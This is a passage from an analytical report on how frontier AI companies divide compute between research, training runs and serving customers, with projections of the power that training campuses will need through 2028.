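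A third of the bill is about $3 billion, so Anthropic earned at least five dollars for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. It could afford to put most of its compute into research because customers paid much more than the compute used to serve them cost.

R&D also seems to have taken most of the compute Anthropic added. Epoch AI estimates that Claude models on other companies' cloud platforms brought in 20 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025 and used about 10% of its compute. If inference compute is proportional to revenue, all of Anthropic's inference took 40 to 50% of its compute that year. Its total compute bill was reportedly $6.8 billion, so inference cost around $3 billion. At the pace of the first half of 2026, the total would be about $18 billion a year and inference would cost less than $6 billion, so inference would have received less than a third of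 the increase. The exact fraction is unreliable because these figures come from press reports and from audited and unaudited accounts, which may define compute differently. But the gap is large enough that R&D would probably still account for most of the increase if the data were better.

The third quarter makes this division less certain. Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Revenue was $16.956 billion, so the compute bill was about $9.8 billion. That is more than in the previous two quarters combined, so the first-half division covers less than half of Anthropic's compute spending from January to September. If serving customers cost as much per dollar of revenue as before, it would have taken at most $3.1 billion in the third quarter, still just under a third of the bill. But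 Anthropic also had to pay much higher prices for some of its chips, and if it bought them mainly to meet customer demand, serving's share of spending would have risen.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares the third-quarter bill with the $433 million Anthropic spent in all of 2023. He finds that OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, about threefold a year.

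Other companies' accounts are harder to use. SpaceX's prospectus shows that infrastructure and cloud-computing costs in its AI business rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion within R&D and by $412 million within the cost of running products. R&D accounted for 78% of the increase. However, the AI business includes the social network X, and these figures exclude a further $1.67 billion rise in depreciation of SpaceX's own AI chips.

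Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. It describes these as mainly shared AI research, but the total also includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI treats the total as weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million H100 equivalents for R&D, which would be a little over 60% of its compute.

### Why a share of spending is not a share of chips

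Shares of spending differ from shares of chips because chip prices vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind pays less than $1 an hour for each H100e, because Google designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. Long-term cloud contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 an hour in August 2025. From October 2026, Google is renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month. This is about $4.50 an hour for each H100e, more than four times what Google pays for its own chips.

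Anthropic has the same problem within a single quarter. In its filing, the company attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to two items, one of which was $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's statement that this compute costs significantly more than compute on multi-year contracts. If a short-term chip cost twice as much as a long-term one, that half of the money would have bought only a third of the chips. If a developer used short-term chips to serve customers and long-term chips for research, its accounts would then much overstate the share of its chips serving customers.

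Companies' shares of spending and capacity can also differ because a company's annual bill reflects its average capacity over the year, while capacity estimates are usually for the end of the year. In 2025 Anthropic spent 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI but ended the year with about 74% as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its Amazon and Google chips are probably cheaper than OpenAI's Nvidia chips.

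The accounts are still useful. Serving makes up one third of the spending, so it could use most of the chips only if each research chip cost more than twice as much as each serving chip. Anthropic would have little apparent reason to pay that much more for research chips, because research, unlike serving customers, can usually be delayed.

### Is inference already two thirds of AI compute?

In November 2025, the consultancy Deloitte forecast that inference would make up about two thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Many sources say that inference already accounts for two thirds. That figure matches Deloitte's forecast, and it is a mistake to quote the forecast as a measurement.

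It also seems to contradict the evidence from frontier developers. In 2025, inference took about half of OpenAI's compute and less than half of Anthropic's. In early 2026, it took less than a third of Anthropic's spending. Clear definitions resolve much of this conflict.

One difference is whether the text that models generate during R&D counts as inference. If a third of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 went on generating text for reinforcement learning, synthetic data or research agents, inference would have been two thirds of its total compute by type of calculation, even though only half of that compute served users. For Anthropic to reach the same share in early 2026, at least half of its R&D compute would have had to go on generating text. Neither fraction is known, but both are plausible because generation can take well over half of the time in a reinforcement-learning run.

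Anthropic has started to publish some of the relevant figures. It thinks the public should be able to track three things, one of which is how compute is allocated, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one week of July 2026, R&D carried out by AI systems used about 12% of the company's R&D compute, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% may include experiments that the AI systems started as well as the text they generated, so it cannot simply be reclassified from training to inference.

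The split also depends on whether the figures include chips that other companies use to run a lab's models. OpenAI's figures probably leave out the Microsoft chips that run its models. Epoch AI's high estimate is that these chips equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including that many would raise serving from 50% to 60% of the compute behind OpenAI's models. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve its models on other companies' platforms, so its accounts already include them.

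The largest difference is whose compute is counted. Deloitte's forecast covered all AI compute, of which frontier developers have less than half. As a rough calculation, suppose that at the end of 2025 R&D used half of OpenAI's compute, 60% of Anthropic's, 80% of the compute at Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, and a million H100e at DeepMind. The figure for Meta is a pure guess. R&D would then have used about 3.9 million H100e, which is 63% of the five developers' compute but only 24% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide.

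On those assumptions, if everyone else used 58% of their chips for inference, it would have made up half of the world's AI compute, which is Deloitte's figure for 2025. That is quite plausible, since recommender systems have to run every time somebody opens an app. For inference to have made up two thirds, everyone else would have needed to use 85% of their chips for it, leaving only about 1.5 million H100e to train all the world's recommender systems, image models and smaller developers' language models.

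## How much power will the largest training runs need?

The power a training run needs depends on how much computation it involves and how quickly the developer wants to finish. The same run can occupy a large campus for a few months or a smaller one for most of a year.

### From computation to gigawatts

The calculation has two steps:

Chips needed = total operations ÷ (duration in seconds × one chip's peak operations per second × utilisation)

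IT power = chips needed × IT power per chip

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Most large runs reach 30 to 40%, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry.

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is a useful test of the formula. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations on at least 100,000 H100s, over perhaps 120 days. At the time, developers mostly trained in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. At that peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁷ operations in 120 days, so xAI's utilisation was around 39%. At roughly 1,500 watts per chip, the run needed 150 MW, which matches EPRI's figure for the site.

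Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, says that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run with a published compute estimate is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If fivefold annual growth continued for three years from then, the largest run for a model released in mid-2028 would use 125 times as much compute, or about 6.25 × 10²⁸ operations.

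If the run lasts 120 days, uses 8-bit arithmetic and achieves 35% utilisation, it needs about 8.6 million H100e. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a reasonable guide to the chips' efficiency, because it should open around then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* projects 5.24 million H100e there on 2,064 MW of IT power, or about 2,540 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, the run needs 3.4 GW of IT power.

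The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | IT power needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 GW |
| Training compute grows fourfold a year | 1.7 GW |
| Training compute grows sixfold a year | 5.9 GW |
| The run lasts nine months | 1.5 GW |
| Utilisation is 20%, the most Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning | 5.9 GW |
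| The developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic | 6.8 GW |
| The chips are only as efficient as those now in Colossus 2 | 7.3 GW |
| The chips are as efficient as those planned for Google's Cedar Rapids site | 2.0 GW |

### Is fivefold growth still happening?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, and the second and third rows of the table reflect that range. The trend is also hard to check after mid-2025. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in July 2026, although a year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Developers rarely publish how much computation their recent models used, so somebody may well have trained a model that large without outsiders knowing.

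Some important models have used less compute than their predecessors. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, puts GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a sixth of GPT-4.5's figure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, though xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any other model. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said other developers are cautious because they want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they pay for a very large run.

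Cost is another reason for doubt. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has a capital cost of about $47 billion for 1,246 MW. At the same rate, a 3.4 GW cluster would cost around $130 billion, more than twice what OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026. Few companies could afford that, even though a developer would normally rent the cluster, spreading the cost over several years, and could use the chips for other work after the run. Growth of four- to fivefold seems more likely than anything faster. That growth would put the mid-2028 run at roughly 2 to 3.5 GW if it lasts four months.

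### The projection of 4 to 16 GW

The best-known forecast of power for single runs is EPRI's, from August 2025. It projects that the largest runs will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The method is a version of the formula above that uses growth rates:

Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in energy efficiency)

The forecast assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9, that efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year, and that runs get 10 to 20% longer each year. The lower efficiency rate is the average of two historical estimates for chips, and the higher one adds a doubling over five years from the move to 8-bit arithmetic. In a simulation that draws values from these ranges, power grows 2.6-fold a year, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9.

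The white paper's trend line is at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. From there, those rates reach 4 and 16 GW in exactly five years, so "by 2030" means the start of 2030, and "by 2028" means the start of 2028. Comparing the forecast with buildings due by the end of 2028 therefore requires another year of growth at the same rates, which would bring the largest run to between 1.9 and 5.7 GW.

The least certain assumption is how long training runs will last. According to Epoch AI, runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and this has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a developer gains little from a run of more than about nine months, because a rival could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish with a better model. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90%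 interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

When training runs stop getting longer, developers can keep compute growing at the old rate only by adding chips faster, which the upper end of the forecast assumes they will do. Epoch AI acknowledges that they may instead accept slower growth in compute, in which case power would also grow more slowly. The white paper describes the higher growth rates as less achievable, and it does not model limits on electricity supply in any detail.

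Other extrapolations fall in the middle of the range. An earlier Epoch AI paper, described in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 10 GW by the end of the decade and notes that the largest American power plant can generate only about 7 GW. Epoch AI produced all of these extrapolations from overlapping data, so they do not independently confirm one another.

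Events since August 2025 have made the lower half of the range look achievable. The central growth rate implies a run of about 540 MW at the start of 2027, and two campuses already have roughly twice that much power or more. No developer has disclosed a run that used all the power at either one, so this shows only that the sites are ready. The most aggressive forecast in the white paper's appendix, Anthropic's prediction that frontier runs would need networked clusters of 5 GW by 2027, looks much less likely to come true. No single campus that Epoch AI tracks will have even half that much power by then.

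### Which campuses could host them?

Colossus 2 became the largest operating campus in Epoch AI's ranking only on 27 November, when Epoch AI raised its estimate of the site's IT power by about a third, from 946 MW. At the start of the month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked it second, behind New Carlisle and ahead of OpenAI's Abilene site (824 MW). The November revision also substantially changed the projections for Colossus 2 and Hyperion, and the table includes these changes.

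| Campus | Users | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 2,064 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,776 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |

These projections can change a lot in a year. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projected that Fairwater would need 3.3 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's current estimate is equivalent to about 2.7 GW, and the completion date has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI also forecast then that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would pass 1 GW of facility power in May 2026, but the site had only 676 MW of IT power at the end of November, or 0.8 to 0.95 GW with overhead.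 A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so any site not already under construction is unlikely to join the table before the end of 2028.

The 3.4 GW run would not fit in any of the five campuses. Meta could do the same computation at Hyperion in about six and a half months instead of four if it used every chip on the campus, but other work would probably take some of them. Three companies use Colossus 2, for example, and Amazon may use its campuses for inference or smaller models if very large runs prove unnecessary.

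Single sites are also growing more slowly than training runs have. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold a year). If training compute grows fivefold a year while the largest site's capacity grows 3.3-fold, runs have to get about 1.5 times longer each year. Run length has been growing at close to that rate, but that cannot continue for long once runs reach nine months. From around 2027, developers will have to slow the growth of training compute or use more than one campus for a run.

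### Training across several campuses

A developer can split pre-training between sites by putting a copy of the model at each one and training each copy on different text. The sites have to combine their adjustments to the weights regularly, or the copies will diverge. Signals travel fast enough to synchronise sites thousands of miles apart, according to EPRI, but the sites need a great deal of fibre-optic capacity between them.

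Ordinary internet connections are too slow to send a large model's adjustments quickly. One set of adjustments for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 16 trillion bits. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second, so it would need about three days to send one set. A dedicated link carrying 10 trillion bits a second would need less than two seconds. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could technically work at frontier scale, but that developers using this method are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

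Developers can also have the parts of a training system communicate less often. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes one such method, DiLoCo, in which the parts train separately for longer and then exchange larger updates, so they are slightly out of sync between exchanges. Reinforcement learning should be even easier to divide, because a site that only generates attempts has to receive new weights and send back text, but does not have to take part in every update to the weights.

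Google has already trained one model, Gemini 1.5, across data centres in several metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Its ability to split training across sites may be why none of the five largest planned campuses is Google's. The company has more than a dozen smaller AI sites, several of them close together around Omaha, and could combine some of them for one run.

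For other companies, a single campus is simpler as long as it is large enough. It needs only one set of permits, and a network at one site has fewer points of failure. Using several sites mainly helps a company use spare power wherever it finds it. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain normal for two years, because the largest run at the end of that period would need about 2.5 million H100e. Hyperion and Fairwater should each have more than that when complete. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Runs above about 2 GW in 2028 would probably have to be among the first exceptions to single-site training.

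### An upper estimate for all final runs

Suppose that in 2028 each of the five frontier developers fills a campus of 1 to 2 GW with one final training run, and that all five runs happen at once. Together they would use 5 to 10 GW, a sixth to a third of the 30 GW reportedly under construction. The five planned campuses in the table total 9.8 GW, which supports the top of this range. A forecast that EPRI cites also supports it, with training for all AI models combined in 2030 taking about five times as much compute as the largest single run.

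The yearly average is much lower. If each run lasts four months, the five runs average 1.7 to 3.3 GW over the year, or 6 to 11% of the 30 GW. During the other eight months, the developers can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments, and they are unlikely to leave such expensive equipment idle.

Longer runs would raise average power over the year if the campuses stayed the same size. Five 2 GW campuses that trained for nine months would average 7.4 GW. But for a fixed amount of computation, the length of the run doesn't change the average, because a longer run needs fewer chips. The mid-2028 example averages 1.1 GW over the year whether it draws 3.4 GW for four months or 1.5 GW for nine. Five runs of that size would average 5.6 GW, a fair high estimate if fivefold growth continues and every developer keeps up.

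The figure could be higher if developers complete more than one large run a year, or link campuses and exceed 2 GW each. It would also be higher if the 30 GW is facility power, because the campus figures are in IT power. The five campuses would then take 22 to 43% of the 30 GW while they were all training, instead of 17 to 33%.

There are also reasons to expect a lower figure. The five developers will probably not all attempt a run of this size in the same year, particularly as SpaceXAI now rents much of its capacity to Anthropic. Some of the power is not new, because Colossus 2 and New Carlisle already have 2.3 GW between them. And 30 GW is a low estimate of what will open. Even if all five developers were training at once on full 2 GW campuses, they would use only 10 to 12%, including overhead, of the 110 to 130 GW of AI capacity likely to exist by the end of 2028.

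## How much more will research and internal use take?

Final training runs are a small part of what companies spend on compute to develop models. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
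| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending in the documents they published to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the models each company released:

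Cost of a run = total operations ÷ (one chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and utilisation rates. Companies pay for research months before they release a model, so the comparison matches each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

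The OpenAI figures come from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last three months of that year. According to Epoch AI, press reports of those documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The largest final run was for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million. Using the highest value for every input gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the total, so the finding does not depend on a precise estimate of that run.

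The Chinese figures are less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs.

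Three companies are also too few to show what determines the share. A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip many experiments and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai is also a follower, but its share is close to OpenAI's.

The share of R&D compute that goes to final training runs is also unlikely to stay fixed. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise to about $9 billion in 2025 (the later estimate is about $8 billion). Final runs therefore probably took less than a tenth of the budget that year. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with the next flagship model, once OpenAI had learned how to use more reinforcement learning effectively.

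Total R&D compute is hard to forecast from the size of final runs. If the five frontier developers' final runs average 1.7 to 5.6 GW over 2028, and final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute, the total could be from 8 to 58 GW. A useful forecast therefore requires estimating the other R&D work directly.

### Experiments, data and agents

No frontier developer has published a full breakdown of its research and internal use. OpenAI's 2024 accounts separated "training" from "research", but outsiders don't know how the company defined each. The evidence from 2026 is good for experiments and internal agents but thin for the rest.

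Researchers usually test an idea on small models before they use it in an expensive run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in data going back to January 2025. Coding agents probably helped, but OpenAI also had much more compute by then, so the data don't show which of the two caused the increase.

The best evidence on reinforcement learning comes from a restriction that OpenAI imposed on 7 August. It limited where staff could run Astra, a new flagship model, because of early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so researchers evidently had other work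 waiting. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing, and that the total fell by only 2 or 3%.

Safety testing can also take a lot of compute when rules tighten. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips running Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments were used to test new safety and security measures. That was a temporary response to an incident, so it is little guide to how much compute evaluation normally takes.

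Synthetic data is even harder to measure, and the available numbers are forecasts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will eventually use 20% of its compute to generate training data, 35% for experiments and only 5 to 10% to run AI systems that do research. That leaves 35 to 40% for training runs and outside users combined. Compute for outside users still grows more than 20-fold from its 2024 level in the scenario.

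Internal use of agents is growing fastest. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the total hours people worked in the research organisation, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long.

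These sums are large per person but a small part of the R&D budget. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, which is common when a few heavy users account for much of the total, the average is about $3,800 per researcher per day, or $950 million a year for a thousand researchers working 250 days. OpenAI values the tokens at the prices it charges customers. If the compute costs half as much, the total falls to about $475 million, or 2% of the $25 billion that OpenAI would spend on R&D compute in 2026 if it split its budget evenly. A tenfold rise in use would bring that share to 20%, and use has been growing fast enough for that to matter well before 2028.

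### The case for almost unlimited demand

Until recently, a company could run only as many experiments as its researchers could think of, program and supervise. If AI agents can do those jobs, the company can add chips to run more agents, and each agent will need further chips for its experiments.

Agents already do a good deal of this work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model reproduces a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later.

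Judgement has improved more slowly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal comparison of Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice of next step held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. OpenAI says it has already built the equivalent of a research intern, which can handle tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, the new demand will arrive as the data centres due in 2028 are opening.

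OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, suggests how large research use could become. About 10,000 agents found a solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). No company could hire that many mathematicians for four days. The agents' work totalled 880,000 hours, which would take one person about 440 years at eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

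The run may not have needed many chips, however. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second with 128,000 tokens of context, 10,000 agents would have needed about 0.2% of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's model of inference capacity. A larger model would have needed more. To use several gigawatts, a company would have to run millions of such agents all year, or give them tasks that take more computing power than writing text.

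Testing ideas takes more compute in AI research than in mathematics. A mathematician's agents can check a proof by computer with little compute, but an agent with an idea for a better training method has to train models to find out whether it works. So although the Navier–Stokes run is good evidence that a company can now get as much research labour as it wants at short notice, it is weak evidence of how much compute AI research will use.

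### Do chips or ideas limit research?

Researchers disagree about how much faster AI progress would be if labour were plentiful but compute were not. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research staff working five times as fast would double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic thought doubling that pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed from its Mythos model, or around 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold.

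METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later spent 11 weeks studying the question inside Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders cannot check these findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at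 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but gives AI less than half the credit. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Tadepalli points instead to the compute that runs experiments, and uses a simple model:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes both people and AI agents. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and R&D compute makes it twice as fast. So if AI doubles the effective workforce and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, a large part of the speed-up comes from the extra chips.

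The same equation shows why automated research could use so much compute. The progress gained from one more chip is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. Doubling labour therefore makes an extra chip 46% more useful, and that gain disappears only once compute has doubled too. On this model, a company whose research workforce grows tenfold has reason to want ten times as much R&D compute.

The equation also implies diminishing returns. If labour stays fixed, ten times as much compute makes progress only 2.8 times as fast. Demand would level off if the effective workforce stopped growing or if companies ran short of ideas worth testing. The second is a serious possibility, because high-level planning is still a tiny part of what OpenAI's researchers ask agents to do. Agents that are good at running experiments but poor at choosing them could use a great many chips for little benefit, and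 managers would eventually limit that use.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites work on both sides of the dispute over whether a lack of compute will slow AI progress. Eth and Davidson explore how better software alone could keep accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu argue that compute and thinking are complements in frontier experiments, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Sceptics use this to argue that a shortage of chips will slow progress. But a company held back by compute will want more of it, so this is a poor reason to expect research to need fewer chips.

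### Human review, efficiency and money

People can still slow the work down. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If every experiment must wait for a person to approve or correct it, the number of experiments will grow more slowly than the number of agents. That limit may not last long, because companies have strong commercial reasons to automate review too.

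Greater efficiency reduces the compute each experiment needs, but total demand falls only if researchers don't respond by running more experiments. Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay that better algorithms probably lead companies to spend more on compute. OpenAI's August figures are consistent with this, since researchers found other uses for most of the freed chips within a week. Efficiency gains would reduce R&D's demand mainly in a company that already had more chips than useful experiments, and no frontier developer has said it is in that position.

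Money is a firmer limit. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.25 GW, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt a year. Half of the 60 to 80 GW of AI capacity likely to open in 2027 and 2028 is 30 to 40 GW, or 23 to 31 GW of IT power if overhead adds 30%. Using that much for R&D would cost $300 to $400 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 rate, six to eight times what OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026.

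If the five frontier developers split the extra cost equally, each would pay $60 to $80 billion. For comparison, Anthropic's total revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI would have to roughly double its R&D compute spending each year, from about $25 billion in 2026 to between $85 and $105 billion in 2028. That is slower than the threefold rise in 2026, so the sum is not absurd, but revenue or outside investment would have to keep growing very quickly. Google would pay less for its own chips, and smaller developers and university laboratories would cover a little of the total.

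Research could therefore probably make use of half the new capacity by 2028, and the harder problem is paying for it.

### Tracking internal and external inference

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if companies published how they use their compute. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how many operations go to pre-training, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Frontier developers probably track most of this already, because they have to plan large runs months ahead. The main work would be classifying jobs consistently, and software could label many of them automatically.

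Comparing a developer's internal and external inference is meant to measure how far AI has taken over AI research. Internal inference can grow simply because the company is growing, but external inference should then grow too, so if both triple in a year, the company may just have become bigger. If internal inference grows fivefold while external inference only doubles, agents are probably doing more of the company's research. The same comparison would also give early evidence of whether the developer's own agents were starting to take capacity from its customers.

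The ratio can mislead because it would rise if customers left, or if engineers made the models customers use cheaper to run. It would also leave out much of agents' demand for chips, because the training experiments they start do not count as inference. A developer whose agents used few tokens but launched thousands of experiments would report little internal inference but a very large research bill, so the figures for experiments would matter at least as much.

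Companies are also reluctant to publish such data because it could reveal to rivals how much compute they have and how productively they use it. Many stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

A simpler measure is compute's share of all R&D spending, which should rise as AI replaces human work. OpenAI's share was about 42% in 2025. But the share also rises when training runs get larger or chips get more expensive. For example, if Anthropic used any of its expensive short-term compute for research in the third quarter of 2026, that would have raised its share even without its agents doing more of the work.

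## How fast is demand for deployed AI growing?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce it was growing only 3.4-fold. If both rates lasted, users would run short of compute even if R&D took none of the new chips. The supply estimate comes from a detailed model of how chips run inference, but the demand estimate rests on a few rough indicators. Newer data has changed the picture for both supply and demand. Epoch AI published the estimates in a newsletter for more informal pieces, as the writers' own views.

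### A model of the world's token supply

Epoch AI asked how many tokens a second the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which belong to its Blackwell generation, ran Kimi K2.6. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, in about 48,000 racks of 72, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens a second.

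Arithmetic speed limits how fast chips can read a request (prefill), and memory speed limits how fast they can write the reply (decoding). While reading, the chips store intermediate results for each token, called the KV cache, so that they don't have to process the token again. To write each new token, they have to fetch this cache and the model's weights from memory.

To generate a 1,000-token reply, a GB200 rack reads Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times, once per token. This takes 868 milliseconds, which all the requests in a batch share. Each request with an 8,000-token input adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading its own KV cache and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, two thirds of it for processing the input.

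Operators can overlap the two stages by processing the next batch's input while the memory is busy with the current batch's replies. A batch of B requests then takes whichever of these times is longer:

Arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

Memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

With 100 requests, memory access takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic takes only 150. The rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second, and most of its arithmetic capacity is idle. Output rises with batch size up to about 869 requests, where both times reach 1.3 seconds and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that, adding requests makes each user wait longer without raising output.

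Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all while reading its weights once. This can triple the speed of generating text for a given batch. Total output rises by a smaller factor, 1.6 to 2, because processing the input takes as long as before. The technique gives no further gain once arithmetic is the limit.

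### Checking the model against real hardware

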